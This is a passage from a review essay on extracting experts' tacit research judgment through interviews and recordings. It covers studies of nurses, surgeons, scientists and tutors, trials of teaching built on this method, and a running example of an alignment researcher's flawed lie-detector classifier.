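Militello divided the incidents wherever the nurse's view of the situation had changed, which gave 117 segments. The coders recorded the cues, the nurse's level of concern and actions, and whether the nurse suspected the disease. Two people independently coded 24 of the segments. Cohen's kappa was about 0.81 for both cues and concern but only 0.50 for actions, so the findings about cues are more reliable than those about what the nurses did.

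Nursing texts often listed the signs without saying which came early and which came late, and they concentrated on the abdomen. The nurses' accounts suggested three groups of cues:

- Early signs in the gut, such as a swelling belly or traces of blood in the stool. One or two of these made an experienced nurse start to suspect the disease and look for more signs.
- Signs of infection elsewhere, such as a change in skin colour or activity. When these appeared together with two or more early gut signs, the nurse would usually tell a doctor or the charge nurse, so that they could stop feeding the baby and investigate.
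- Late signs in the gut, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen. Any one of these meant that the baby needed immediate attention.

The experienced nurses also considered each sign in the context of the particular baby. If a measurement was out of range, they searched the baby's chart for a harmless explanation before becoming more worried. A learner gets more from these rules than from a list of signs, because the rules include which combinations matter and what to do about them. A comparable rule for AI research might be to look at the data when a score is surprisingly high, and to run a new test when the two sets of prompts also differ visibly.

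Militello was surprised to find few differences between the experienced and less experienced nurses. All five of the less experienced nurses had at least two years in nursing, which may have been long enough to learn the strategies. With only five of them, the study could also have missed real differences. It shows that working nurses knew things that were missing from the texts, but not what makes the best nurses better than the rest. The rules also come from the nurses' recollections, and a cue that nurses often remember may not predict the disease well. Testing whether it does would require medical records from babies who did and did not develop the disease.

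### Twenty-nine decisions in science and engineering

Price, Kim and colleagues (2020) used a version of the method to study research, interviewing 52 experienced scientists, engineers and doctors for *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering*. In 22 informal interviews, they asked how people in the field solve problems and drew up a first list of decisions. People who supervised students or junior staff were especially helpful because they had seen how beginners go wrong.

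Price and colleagues then held 31 structured interviews of about an hour each. Each expert chose a problem they had solved at work and remembered in detail, then explained step by step what they did and what they had to decide. The interviewers followed up with questions about critical decisions, alternatives and how a student would have approached the same problem. Coders searched the transcripts for choices that the expert had stated or that the expert's actions implied. They merged overlapping items, which reduced the list from 42 decisions to 29.

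The same decisions came up in every field. All 29 had appeared by the fifth structured interview, and each interview contained 85% of them on average. Every expert had to decide which features of the problem were important, which possible solutions to consider and how to get the information they needed. The percentages for some other decisions were lower:

| Decision | Share of interviews |
|---|---|
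| Is my approach working? | 94% |
| What are the most difficult or uncertain parts? | 90% |
| Is this information believable? | 77% |
| Can the problem be solved, and is it worth the effort? | 74% |
| Is this unexpected result significant? | 71% |
| What is important in the field? | 61% |

Engineers in companies often work on problems that someone else has assigned, and the importance of a patient's problem is obvious to a doctor, so the low figure for importance does not mean that experts neglect it.

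The interviews show how the decisions fit together. One doctor had a patient with liver failure who had previously been diagnosed with HIV. Some features of the case did not fit HIV, so the doctor doubted the diagnosis, and the team looked for an illness that could cause liver failure and also produce a false positive HIV test. After narrowing down the possibilities, they suspected Q fever, a bacterial infection they could test for. A biologist whose worms kept crawling off the plate had to decide whether the problem was worth solving, and switched to a strain that crawled off less.

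Experts made these decisions in many different orders and often returned to earlier ones, so the list is not a step-by-step procedure. In every interview, however, the expert adopted a "predictive framework" early on. This is a mental model of a problem's key features and how they affect each other, which the expert uses to predict results and notice when something is wrong. In the invented example, the researcher's framework includes the fact that a classifier will use any difference between two sets of prompts, even one unrelated to lying.

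Price and colleagues chose to record which decisions the experts made, but not how they made them. They argued that people remember an action more accurately than the reason for it, and that reasons vary too much between fields to fit in one list. This avoids much of Nisbett and Wilson's objection, but leaves out most of what a learner needs. A student could work through the whole list, ask "is this information believable?" about the 97% score, and answer yes. An interviewer could use the critical decision method to collect the missing cues and expectations for a particular field, and use the 29 decisions to find parts of the story that an expert has skipped.

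To test reliability, two coders independently coded the same two interviews, and in each they agreed on 28 of the 29 decisions. The evidence that the list is complete is weaker. The coders began with a list and looked for matches, and they sometimes used their own knowledge of the field to infer a decision that the expert had not mentioned. The experts agreed with the list when they saw it at the end of their interviews, but people easily agree with sensible descriptions of their own work. Omissions are a general problem with experts' accounts, and other studies have measured them by comparing experts' explanations with their actions.

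The sample has gaps that matter for AI research. The team found its volunteer experts through personal and professional contacts, and only one of the 31 structured interviews was with a computer scientist. Every expert described a problem they had eventually solved. Price and colleagues point out that these stories included many dead ends, but projects abandoned altogether, like the lie detector, could not appear. The study is therefore less informative about when to give up, which is a large part of choosing what to work on.

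### Interviews as training data for language models

Developers can also train language models on examples of expert reasoning. In *BC Protocol*, Zou and Xu (2026) propose collecting these examples from a conversation between a subject expert and a "knowledge engineer", who looks for gaps in the expert's reasoning and asks about them. Each is free to challenge the other. Zou and Xu argue that two experts in the same subject would share too many assumptions to notice what the other had left out.

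The expert and a questioner discuss one of the expert's decisions without a script. The questioner should know enough to follow the expert, but not so much that the answers seem obvious. At a natural pause, the questioner may change one of the expert's unstated assumptions and ask what would follow. In the lie detector case, the questioner might ask, "What if the honest prompts had contained a made-up story too?" The questioner also decides when to stop. Zou and Xu warn that stopping too early leaves steps hidden, while going on too long leads the expert to invent reasons. Afterwards, someone transcribes the recording, removes small talk and most of the questions, and divides the rest into separate examples of reasoning.

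Zou and Xu tested the method on themselves, with Zou as the questioner and Xu as the expert on fiction. They produced 20 examples through conversation, and Xu wrote 20 more alone on the same topics. Three language models, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every example from 1 to 5 on five qualities without being told how it had been produced.

| Quality | Conversation | Writing alone |
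|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of the reasoning | 4.80 | 1.30 |
| Completeness of the reasoning | 2.91 | 2.63 |
| Unstated assumptions made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Consideration of "what if" alternatives | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Information density | 3.02 | 4.07 |

Only the differences in naturalness and information density were statistically significant. The conversations took only about three hours in total. But hesitation, trial and error and self-correction raised the naturalness score, and these are normal in speech, while people usually remove them when they write. The experiment changed the medium and added a questioner at the same time, so we cannot tell whether the questions made any difference. A fairer comparison would have had Xu talk through the same topics alone.

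The questioner's main job was to bring out what the expert takes for granted, but the conversations scored no better on this than writing alone. Zou and Xu suggest that the models may have given credit for technical terms that only hinted at an assumption, and that Xu may be unusually explicit when writing. They also say that neither of them had any training in asking "what if" questions. Any of these explanations could be right, but a study of one pair working on fiction can't distinguish between them. Zou and Xu also didn't train a model on the examples, so the study doesn't show whether hesitations and changes of mind would teach a model better judgment or only a more hesitant style.

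## Comparing what experts say with what they do

To find out how many steps an expert forgot to mention in an interview, someone has to compare the expert's explanation with a fuller account of the task. The omission rate is the share of the task's steps or decisions that the explanation leaves out. It is easiest to measure in surgery, where a procedure goes roughly the same way each time and someone can list its steps.

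### Surgeons teaching a procedure

Sullivan and colleagues (2014), in *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations*, filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open an airway through the front of the neck. They then interviewed each expert using cognitive task analysis. For comparison, they interviewed three more surgeons in the same way and drew up a "gold standard" list of 46 steps.

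| Type of step | Steps on the list | Average number left out while teaching | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Action | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decision | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |

The experts often named an action without saying how to do it, and explained the "how" for only 13% of the actions. In the interviews, they described 44% of all the steps before the interviewer began prompting them and 66% afterwards. Prompting recovered many of the missing steps, but about a third of all the steps were still missing. These percentages are rough because there were only three teachers and five decisions. If a teacher mentions one more decision, that teacher's omission rate for decisions falls by 20 points.

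An earlier study from the same group, *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008), shows how such a list is made. The team filmed three surgeons performing a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera, in front of trainees who had seen few colonoscopies. They asked the surgeons to think out loud and be as thorough as possible. The lead investigator then reviewed the films and interviewed each surgeon about their thinking. The team used the interviews to list 26 essential steps and a set of decisions, such as how hard to push without causing harm. They then checked how many of these steps and decisions the surgeons had mentioned while teaching.

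| | Steps named | Steps explained | Decisions mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers, so a lack of teaching skill probably doesn't explain the gaps. They also probably weren't holding details back to avoid overloading the trainees, because they had been told to be thorough.

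The way a team makes its list of steps can raise the omission rate. Suppose three surgeons each describe 30 steps, of which 20 are common to all three and the other 10 are unique to that surgeon. The combined list would have 50 steps, so each surgeon would have an omission rate of 40% even if all three had described their own method completely. Sullivan and Ortega's team had no established list of steps for a colonoscopy, so one analyst built theirs from interviews with the same three surgeons whose omissions the team measured.

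A list can also make the omission rate too low, because it contains only what some surgeon eventually put into words. If no surgeon can describe a cue, the cue is not on the list, and leaving it out of an explanation does not count as an omission.

### Psychologists explaining their own experiments

David Feldon, who studies how people learn research skills, compared researchers' accounts with the steps they had taken themselves. His participants ranged from novices to experts. They designed simulated psychology experiments, analysed the results and explained how they were solving the problem. Feldon (2007), in *Experimental design and analysis strategies*, identified three strategies, which the invented lie detector from the previous section can illustrate:

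- Start from a strong prediction based on a theory, and interpret the results in relation to it. A researcher who believes the detector is measuring prompt length might predict that its score will collapse on prompts of equal length.
- Start with a complicated exploratory design and look for patterns that suggest a hypothesis. The researcher might vary the length, topic and type of lie all at once.
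- Use the simplest designs possible and add up the results one at a time. The researcher might change only the length, then only the topic.

The participants described their strategies clearly but left out at least 48% of the steps they had taken. People at all levels of expertise used the same three strategies, so a learner can't work out what makes an expert better from the strategy alone. Some of the difference may lie in the unmentioned steps, such as deciding which comparison to make first.

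Feldon (2010), in *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?*, found that the explanations people did give were largely inaccurate. People made inaccurate statements more often when they did more abstract thinking, such as building a mental model of the problem or assessing the situation. This may be because abstract thinking is hard to describe correctly, or because people who think and talk more make more statements of every kind, including inaccurate ones.

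Feldon points out that research training usually relies on researchers' own accounts of what they do, so students may struggle partly because those accounts are wrong. Inaccurate accounts are probably worse for students than incomplete ones. A student following an incomplete explanation will often get stuck and ask a question, but a plausible false reason, of the type Nisbett and Wilson described, gives the student no cause to doubt it. If abstract thinking really is the hardest to report, the problem will be worst for research judgment, which involves a lot of it. When a mentor explains how they caught an error, the student could ask to go through the original logs with them.

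### General skills and knowledge of the field

Recordings can also show which of an expert's habits would be useful on other problems. *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999) compared four psychologists who studied memory, six social or developmental psychologists, and 30 undergraduates. The two groups of psychologists had similar experience and publication records, except that the memory researchers had each published about 20 papers on memory and the others one or two.

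Participants had up to 40 minutes to investigate the spacing effect, which is that people remember material better if they spread out their study sessions. Schunn and Anderson supplied two possible explanations. One was that spreading out the sessions links a memory to more varied surroundings, which makes it more likely that some will resemble the surroundings at the test. The other was that people forget information more slowly when it has recurred at long intervals. Participants chose settings for six variables, such as the number of study sessions and the delay before the test, predicted the results, and then saw simulated data with a little noise. A computer recorded their keystrokes while they thought aloud.

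All ten psychologists referred to the theories when designing their first experiment. Among undergraduates, 64% of those with higher maths scores and 6% of those with lower scores ever did so while designing an experiment. Undergraduates who did not mention the theories in their first experiment mostly varied the number of study sessions, the setting at the top left of the screen. The psychologists chose sensible values to compare and almost never mistook noise for a real effect. More than a third of the undergraduates justified a conclusion about at least one theory purely by their own experience or expectations, without mentioning their data.

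The memory researchers differed from the other psychologists mainly in what they knew about memory. They were more likely to vary the type of test because they knew that many memory effects depend on it. They always set the delay before the test in the same range as the gaps between study sessions, where one of the theories makes important predictions, but the other psychologists often didn't. All the memory researchers correctly rejected the theory about surroundings, but far fewer of the other participants did.

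Knowledge of the field also changed which general advice was worth following. The social and developmental psychologists kept their experiments simple, never varying more than two things at once. The memory researchers ran fewer experiments, with more complicated designs, and could still interpret the results. Starting simply is the more useful habit for someone new to a field, but a learner who watched only the memory researchers might decide that complicated designs are better.

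Schunn and Anderson suggest that scientists may not be aware of using some of these skills, such as holding the other settings constant from one experiment to the next. An interview could easily miss such a habit, which is obvious in a log of keystrokes. The comparisons between the two groups of psychologists are uncertain because the groups were small. To avoid missing real differences, Schunn and Anderson marked any result with a p-value below 0.2, a much looser threshold than the usual 0.05. They supplied the question and both theories, so the task did not test how well participants choose a problem.

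In *How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise* (Schraagen, 1990), 19 people worked on a vaguer problem. They thought aloud while planning a study for a cola manufacturer that had received complaints and wanted to know exactly what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Four participants were specialists in sensory psychology. Three were "design experts" with at least ten years' experience of designing experiments, but none in that area. The others were undergraduates and graduate students.

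The design experts often imagined running the study step by step and noticed problems as they did so. One had just described giving someone a drink when he realised that its taste might affect how the next one tasted. He wondered whether people should eat some bread, wait a minute or drink something neutral, but didn't know enough about taste research to choose. He would also imagine an experiment finished and ask, "When you have those data, what can you do with them?" This led him to reject two designs before working out their details.

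The specialists rarely needed to imagine the study in this way. They also stated fewer principles of experimental design, about five each compared with 15 for the design experts. Schraagen had predicted this, expecting specialists to build the principles into their plans without mentioning them. Two of the specialists questioned the problem itself, suggesting that the complaints might have been caused by the price, the look of the bottles or detergent left inside them, and not by the taste of the cola.

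In the later paper on this problem, *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design* (1993), Schraagen reports that the design experts reasoned much like specialists but produced considerably worse plans. According to Schunn and Anderson, these plans were logical but, for practical reasons, unlikely to work.

A strong researcher recorded working on a familiar problem will therefore make better decisions but may explain less. On a slightly unfamiliar problem, they will probably say more about their general principles but make some poor choices. A learner would benefit from both types of recording, ideally of the same person. The evidence for this trade-off is thin, since it comes from seven experts and Schraagen coded their transcripts without a second coder.

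General skills may not help much in a distant field. Schunn and Anderson describe an experiment by Voss, Tyler and Yengo (1983), who asked people how they would increase Soviet crop production. Political scientists, including those who did not specialise in the Soviet Union, spent a long time working out what the problem was and proposed a few broad solutions. Chemists behaved like undergraduates, listing many concrete solutions with little analysis. The chemists may have had the right skills but lacked the knowledge to apply them. An alignment researcher could probably learn more from recordings of other machine learning researchers than from those of equally good chemists.

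Reading papers also calls for general skills and knowledge of the field. In *Expert–Novice Comparison Reveals Pedagogical Implications for Students’ Analysis of Primary Literature* (Nelms and Segura-Totten, 2019), six biology lecturers and 11 undergraduates thought aloud while reading an article about rats infected with a parasite. None of the lecturers worked on that topic. They summarised the text and took notes to keep track of it, and they analysed and evaluated the data more often than the students. One lecturer worked out which statistical comparison the article should contain before reaching it, then said they would have used the same design. Another criticised the article for citing studies without giving their evidence.

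Students could immediately copy the habit of asking what test the authors should have run, though they need some knowledge of statistics to answer. The interviewers also asked discussion questions during the reading, and about a fifth of the coded material came from the answers. The lecturers might therefore not have thought of some of their evaluations if they had been reading alone.

### What scientists forget about their own discoveries

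Simulated tasks last less than an hour, while a real discovery may take months. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a sabbatical at Stanford in the early 1990s watching other scientists think, according to The Transmitter's *In memoriam Kevin Dunbar*. For *How scientists think*, he followed four leading molecular biology laboratories for a year. After several months, he chose to concentrate on their weekly meetings, where someone presents new results and colleagues suggest interpretations and experiments. People at these meetings explain much of their reasoning aloud without being prompted. Dunbar found recordings of these meetings more accurate and complete than interviews, laboratory notebooks or papers.

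One of his recordings captured a discovery. A postdoctoral researcher had expected one kind of immune cell to enter the heart and another to enter the joints, but had found both kinds in both places. The head of the laboratory asked how this could happen, and then asked more narrowly what the two kinds had in common. The postdoc thought of a colleague's experiments and suggested a chemical feature that both might share. As others joined in, the group realised that getting into an organ and starting a disease there, which they had been treating as one process, had to be separate mechanisms.

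One week, one month, three months and nine months after the discovery, Dunbar asked the postdoc how it had come about. The postdoc never recalled the analogies people used at the meeting or that the group had worked out the answer together, so someone relying only on these accounts would have missed how the discovery was made. An interviewer using the critical decision method might have recovered more by taking the postdoc through the meeting in stages.

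Other scientists in the study also rarely remembered the analogies they had used. Dunbar counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings, and all but two compared one piece of biology with another. Scientists used the other two to explain something to colleagues, in one case by comparing a chance result with a monkey typing Shakespeare. When researchers compared two things within the same organism, they usually had a specific earlier experiment in mind, often one from their own laboratory. To imitate this, a newcomer would have to know what the laboratory had already tried, including failures it never published.

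Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker also studied how scientists decide which odd results to pursue. In four meetings of one laboratory, they found 22 expected results and 18 unexpected ones. The unexpected results led to 176 exchanges among group members, compared with 23 for the expected ones. Eight of the ten results that contradicted a hypothesis led to a new hypothesis.

Dunbar's later analysis suggests that scientists' response to a surprising result depended on when it appeared and what it contradicted. Early in a project, they ignored a surprise if it contradicted only an assumption they had made to get the experiment working, but pursued it if it challenged a central assumption of the field. Late in a project, they pursued both kinds. This seems sensible, since new experiments often fail for mundane reasons, and it is more specific than the usual advice to pay attention to anomalies.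 In alignment research, it might mean fixing an odd score on the first day and moving on, but investigating the same score if it appears after the method has worked for a month.

Dunbar chose the laboratories because they were outstanding and did not record ordinary ones for comparison. He attributed their success to choosing risky and difficult topics, but ordinary laboratories may have taken similar risks and failed. People at a meeting are also talking to an audience, and nearly half the analogies explained something, usually a method. The speakers may not have needed them when thinking alone.

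### Recording work at the desk

Researchers also make many decisions alone at a computer. Khanh Chi Le's *ScholaWrite2.0* (2026) describes a student project at the University of Minnesota that has begun to record this work. Three researchers with different levels of experience each recorded two sessions of one to two hours on a real project. Afterwards, they wrote or talked about their goals, difficulties and attitudes to AI tools. The aim is to help AI research assistants understand why researchers do something, as well as what they do.

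The project grew out of *ScholaWrite* (2025), a dataset of keystrokes from ten graduate students in computer science who were writing papers. Annotators labelled each keystroke with the intention behind it, such as improving the fluency of a sentence. Le's team plans to label the new recordings in three layers. In the lie detector example, the labels might be:

- Action: sorting the prompts by length.
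- Strategy: looking for a difference between the honest and lying prompts that has nothing to do with lying.
- Goal: finding out whether the detector works.

The recording shows only the action, so an annotator has to infer the strategy and may settle for a plausible one. The team could ask the researchers to label part of their own sessions the same day and see where the two sets of labels disagree. The researchers could be wrong too, but the disagreements would show which labels to distrust. The pilot's main contribution so far is a method, since it has at most 12 hours of recordings and the team has yet to annotate and analyse them.

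### Omission rates when there is no complete list

The figures from surgery depend on a list of the steps a competent surgeon should take, and nobody can write such a list for open-ended research. In Schunn and Anderson's task, the memory researchers and the other psychologists designed different experiments, and both approaches made sense given what each group knew. If either group's steps became the standard, the other group would appear to have skipped steps. The 29 decisions that Price and colleagues identified are a useful checklist, but a scientist who doesn't mention one of them may not have faced it.

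Feldon's method avoids this problem by comparing each person's explanation with their own actions. A research group could record a session, ask the researcher to explain it, and count how many of the recorded steps appear in the explanation. The result would still depend on what counts as a step. If a log contains 40 commands and the researcher mentions ten, the omission rate is 75%. Someone else might group the same commands into 12 decisions and find that the researcher mentioned nine, for a rate of 25%. Both counts are valid, so omission rates of 73% for surgeons in one study and 48% for psychologists in another do not show that surgeons explain themselves worse.

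Some omissions also matter more than others. If the researcher in the lie detector example forgets to mention opening the prompt file, a newcomer will work that out, but a newcomer who isn't told that the lying prompts were longer will not understand why the researcher dropped the project. It would be more useful to give newcomers the explanation and a similar problem, then see which decisions they still get wrong.

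Choosing a problem is harder to study because it leaves few traces. A researcher may consider 20 ideas over a month and write down only one, so nobody can count the reasons that are missing from a later account. The omission rate might be higher than in surgery, because the choice involves a lot of abstract thinking, and Feldon found that people often describe such thinking inaccurately. It might be lower, because researchers deliberate over the choice for weeks, and Ericsson and Simon's model predicts that deliberate thoughts are easier to report than automatic ones. A research group could test this by recording its discussions while it chooses a project, then asking each member six months later why they chose it.

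## Controlled trials of teaching from extracted expertise

Researchers have tested whether recovering more of what experts know improves learners' own work. They taught one group from the results of a cognitive task analysis (CTA) and another in the usual way, then compared how well the two groups performed.

### The average gain

*Self-Efficacy Change Associated with a Cognitive Load-Based Intervention* (Feldon, Franco and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2013 meta-analysis, co-written by Feldon, of controlled studies of training based on cognitive task analysis (CTA) in various fields. People who learned from CTA-based training did much better on average than people whose teachers had chosen and presented the content in other ways (mean Hedges' g = 0.871).

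Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary within a group:

g = (1 − 3 / (4N − 9)) × (CTA average − comparison average) / standard deviation

N is the total number of people in the study. The first factor corrects for small studies tending to overestimate effects, and it lowers the result by about 4% when N is 20. Suppose the comparison group averages 60 on a test with a standard deviation of 10. A g of 0.871 would put the CTA group's average at 68.7. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average CTA trainee would do better than about 81% of the comparison group.

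The effect varied substantially with the CTA method and the training setting, so the average poorly predicts the effect of any particular course. Analysts also adapt CTA to each job, which makes it hard to know what a new course must copy to get the same gain. There were fairly few studies, and in most fields small studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published, which tends to inflate averages.

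### Teaching biology students to interpret results

The trials that came closest to testing research skill took place in an introductory biology course at a public university in the southeastern United States. Feldon and colleagues analysed data from 2,078 students over five consecutive terms, from spring 2008 to spring 2010. The students watched short weekly videos on how biologists do research, from spotting a promising trend in data or earlier papers to designing an experiment and drawing conclusions.

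Eight of these videos had two versions, each five to ten minutes long. In one, a biology professor who had won several teaching awards explained the topic in his own way. In the other, he delivered a script based on CTA interviews with three expert biologists. He wore the same clothes in the same room for both, and he recorded his own lectures before he saw the scripts so that the scripts could not influence him.

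Feldon and colleagues assigned whole laboratory sections at random, which put 1,052 students in the CTA group and 1,026 in the comparison group. Neither the students nor their teaching assistants knew about the study, and each assistant taught only one version. Students watched each video at home and again in the laboratory, where they discussed it briefly.

At the end of the course, students investigated how fruit flies inherit a trait. The course supplied the question, the hypothesis and the methods, and each student wrote a report alone. Graders scored the reports with a detailed rubric, which Feldon and colleagues grouped into four parts.

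| Part of the report | What the graders looked for | Advantage of the CTA group |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Why the question matters, accurate use of earlier work | Not significant |
| Hypotheses | Testability, scientific merit | Not significant |
| Results | Choice, presentation and analysis of data | Not significant |
| Discussion | Sound conclusions, other explanations, limitations, implications | d = 0.36 |

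Cohen's d is Hedges' g without the correction for small studies. A d of 0.36 means that the average student in the CTA group wrote a better discussion than about 64% of the comparison group. This effect is less than half the average in the meta-analysis, but the intervention was only a few minutes of video a week, and an award-winning teacher taught the comparison group.

Feldon and colleagues treated the discussion as the main measure because the course had supplied the hypothesis and methods, so they expected students' hypotheses and results to look alike. That reason does not apply to framing, because students had to explain for themselves why the study was worth doing. The CTA videos had taught them how researchers find a promising question, but made no clear difference to framing, which of the four parts comes closest to judging the importance of a problem.

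The gain in the discussion is still relevant to research judgment. A student who looks for other explanations of a fruit fly result is using the same skill as the researcher in the invented lie detector example, who suspected that prompt length explained the 97% score. The trial suggests that explicit instruction can improve this skill in beginners, at least on a problem with a known answer.

The instruction may have helped weaker students most. A scientific reasoning test at the start of the course predicted report scores much better in the comparison group than in the CTA group. One explanation is that students with strong reasoning skills can work out steps that a lecturer omits, while others need to be told them. Feldon and colleagues cite similar findings by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who reported in 1984 that more specific, procedural teaching cut the correlation between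 students' aptitude and achievement from 0.60 to 0.25.

Up to about a third of the values were missing for some measures, partly because students left the course or did not hand in work. The analysis used a standard statistical method to allow for this, but the comparison could still be distorted if one set of videos led more weak students to leave.

A Grantome abstract for a double-blind project of the same design proposes that students abandon science partly because nobody explicitly teaches them how to solve scientific problems. *Translating Expertise Into Effective Instruction* (Feldon, Timmer and colleagues, 2010) studied both the quality of laboratory reports and student retention. That paper and the 2018 analysis draw on the same CTA, and probably on some of the same students, so they are not two independent trials.

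Retention matters to a university, but a student may stay because the course felt manageable and not because they learned to reason better. The 2018 results on confidence are a reason to separate how students feel about a course from how well they reason. Students in the CTA group ended the course more confident of succeeding in it, although the difference was statistically significant only after Feldon and colleagues adjusted for report quality. Report quality explained almost none of the variation in confidence, 0.1% in the CTA group and 2.4% in the comparison group. A newcomer's greater confidence in their judgment after studying an expert's records is therefore not evidence that their judgment has improved.

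### Content or presentation

A course based on CTA usually differs from an ordinary course in two ways. Its content is more complete, because interviews recover steps that experts leave out when they teach. Its designers also tend to arrange it as a procedure, with actions and decisions in order, whereas a lecturer is more likely to explain principles and illustrate them with examples. If students do better, either difference could be responsible. Feldon and Stowe pointed out in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* that earlier trials had confounded the two.

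A research group has to do the interviews if the gain comes from the content they extract, but if it comes from how the content is arranged, a good teacher could get the same gain by rewriting existing advice as a list of steps.

The invented lie detector example shows that specific information need not take the form of a procedure. "Check whether anything besides lying separates your two sets of prompts" is an instruction, but a vague one that anyone could write. "Classifiers often pick up differences in text length, and a model trained on length alone will reveal this in ten minutes" is specific, though not written as a procedure, and obtaining it might require an interview.

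Feldon and Stowe analysed the lessons from both conditions of an experiment that was still running, probably the biology trial. They compared how much of the effect they could attribute to more specific information and to the choice between a procedural and a conceptual format. Specificity accounted for significantly more of the variance. In the biology videos, coders judged that the CTA version gave more specific task-relevant information than the professor's own version in 33 of 83 matched segments, and that the professor's version gave more in none.

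The extra detail did not make the videos harder to follow. Another 42 students each watched one version and rated the mental effort it required on a nine-point scale. The average rating was 5.35 for the CTA version and 5.56 for the professor's own version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is useful evidence for doing the interviews, but it comes from analysing lessons in which both features changed together. A direct test would need four versions of each video: specific and procedural, specific and conceptual, general and procedural, and general and conceptual. A fifth version, in which the professor spends a few extra days writing the most detailed script he can without any interviews, would also be useful. An award-winning lecturer speaking for ten minutes may leave out steps that he could easily have supplied if asked for more detail.

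### Rules that a language model inferred from experts' replies

All of these trials depended on what experts could tell a skilled interviewer. Another approach is to record experts' decisions and have a language model work out the rules behind them. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in mathematics tutoring.

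They used 700 short conversations between tutors and children in grades one to five, which Wang and colleagues had collected for a study published in 2024. Each conversation ends with a child's mistake, followed by the novice tutor's original reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. In one, the problem is that Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the child answers that Mike has ten left. The novice tutor calls this a good try and awards a point for responding. The expert also praises the attempt, but then suggests drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike eats.

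Wang and colleagues had also interviewed four expert tutors using CTA and summarised their thinking as three decisions: what type of error the child has made, which strategy to use, and what the strategy is meant to achieve. Each decision has a list of options, and the strategies include giving a hint, simplifying the question and encouraging the student.

Cho and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 of the conversations, with both replies to each mistake, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. One typical result was a list of eight steps:

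1. Identify the mistake.
2. Acknowledge the student's effort.
3. Clarify the concept.
4. Ask probing questions.
5. Give an example that corrects the mistake.
6. Encourage another attempt.
7. Check that the student understands.
8. End with encouragement.

They also produced two other sets of rules with GPT-4o. For one, they gave it the same conversations but limited its answer to three steps, to match the experts' version. For the other, they gave it no conversations, so it had to rely on its existing knowledge of teaching.

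For the main experiment, Cho and colleagues recruited American adults online who were not teachers and had never tutored mathematics, and randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups each received one set of rules, and the fifth received none. Everyone saw the same three example conversations with expert replies, and the groups with rules also saw explanations of how two of the steps applied. After one practice question, each person wrote replies to five mistakes.

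GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. It was told that a useful reply helps children find and correct their own mistakes and get similar questions right in future. A caring reply expresses kindness or concern. Cho and colleagues averaged the two scores and subtracted the result from the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake, so a smaller gap means the novice's reply scored closer to the expert's.

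| Rules the novices received | People in the analysis | Estimated gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's, without conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's, from conversations, in three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
| Experts' own, from interviews | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, from conversations, in any number of steps | 91 | −0.09 |

The novices with the eight-step list came 0.517 points closer to the experts than those with the experts' own rules, a statistically significant difference. On average, the eight-step group's replies scored about the same as the experts', but the margin of error runs from about 0.6 points in the experts' favour to 0.8 in the novices'. Individual replies varied far more than the groups did. In a simpler analysis with group as the only predictor, group explained about 1% of the variation in the gap.

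Each group began with 100 people, and Cho and colleagues removed those who ignored the instructions or failed a check on whether they had read the rules. The group without rules did not take this check and lost only one person. Comparisons with that group may therefore make the rules look a little more effective than they were, because the check removed some inattentive people from the other four groups only. The comparison between the eight-step list and the experts' rules is fairer, since those groups lost similar numbers.

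### A warmer tone or a more useful reply

Novices who used the eight-step list came 0.818 points closer to the experts' caring scores than novices who used the experts' own rules. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. It must have been roughly 0.2 points, since the overall score is the average of the caring and usefulness scores.

Cho and colleagues looked for an explanation in the rules. The eight-step list says to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, which anyone can do immediately. In the experts' rules, encouragement is one of about ten options under a broader decision. Around 60% of the eight-step group's replies opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try", compared with around 40% in the group whose rules GPT-4o had written without seeing any conversations.

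Kindness is part of teaching young children, and experts may not mention it because they take it for granted. If so, the model recovered something valuable that the interviews had missed. But an opening phrase is also the easiest part of an expert's reply to copy. In the cookie example, the novice tutor had already praised the child's attempt, and the expert added the idea of drawing the cookies. A trial in alignment research would have the same problem if it graded how careful a newcomer's analysis sounds, because a newcomer could learn to open every report with a paragraph about uncertainty and still miss that the lying prompts were longer.

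The three-step version also casts doubt on the explanation in the paper's title, that the model explained the experts better than they could explain themselves. GPT-4o wrote those three steps from behaviour in the same 320 conversations, and the experts' three steps came from interviews, yet there was no measurable difference between novices who used one set and novices who used the other. The eight-step list may therefore owe much of its success to its form, which tells a novice what to do in order, while the experts' rules list things to decide. Feldon and Stowe described this confound, and a fairer trial would have an editor turn the experts' interviews into an eight-step list too.

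The two sets of rules may have differed in usefulness even though the difference in scores was not significant. GPT-4o may have scored usefulness less accurately than caring, which would make a real difference harder to detect. To check its scores, Cho and colleagues had four undergraduates and four doctoral students, all with tutoring experience, rate 40 replies, with six of them rating each reply. The correlation between the people's rankings and GPT-4o's was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness.

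The raters in this check mostly judged replies written by GPT-4o, not by the novices in the experiment. The check also compares one set of opinions with another. No child read the new replies, so nobody knows which rules would have helped a child solve the next problem.

### Tests for copied style

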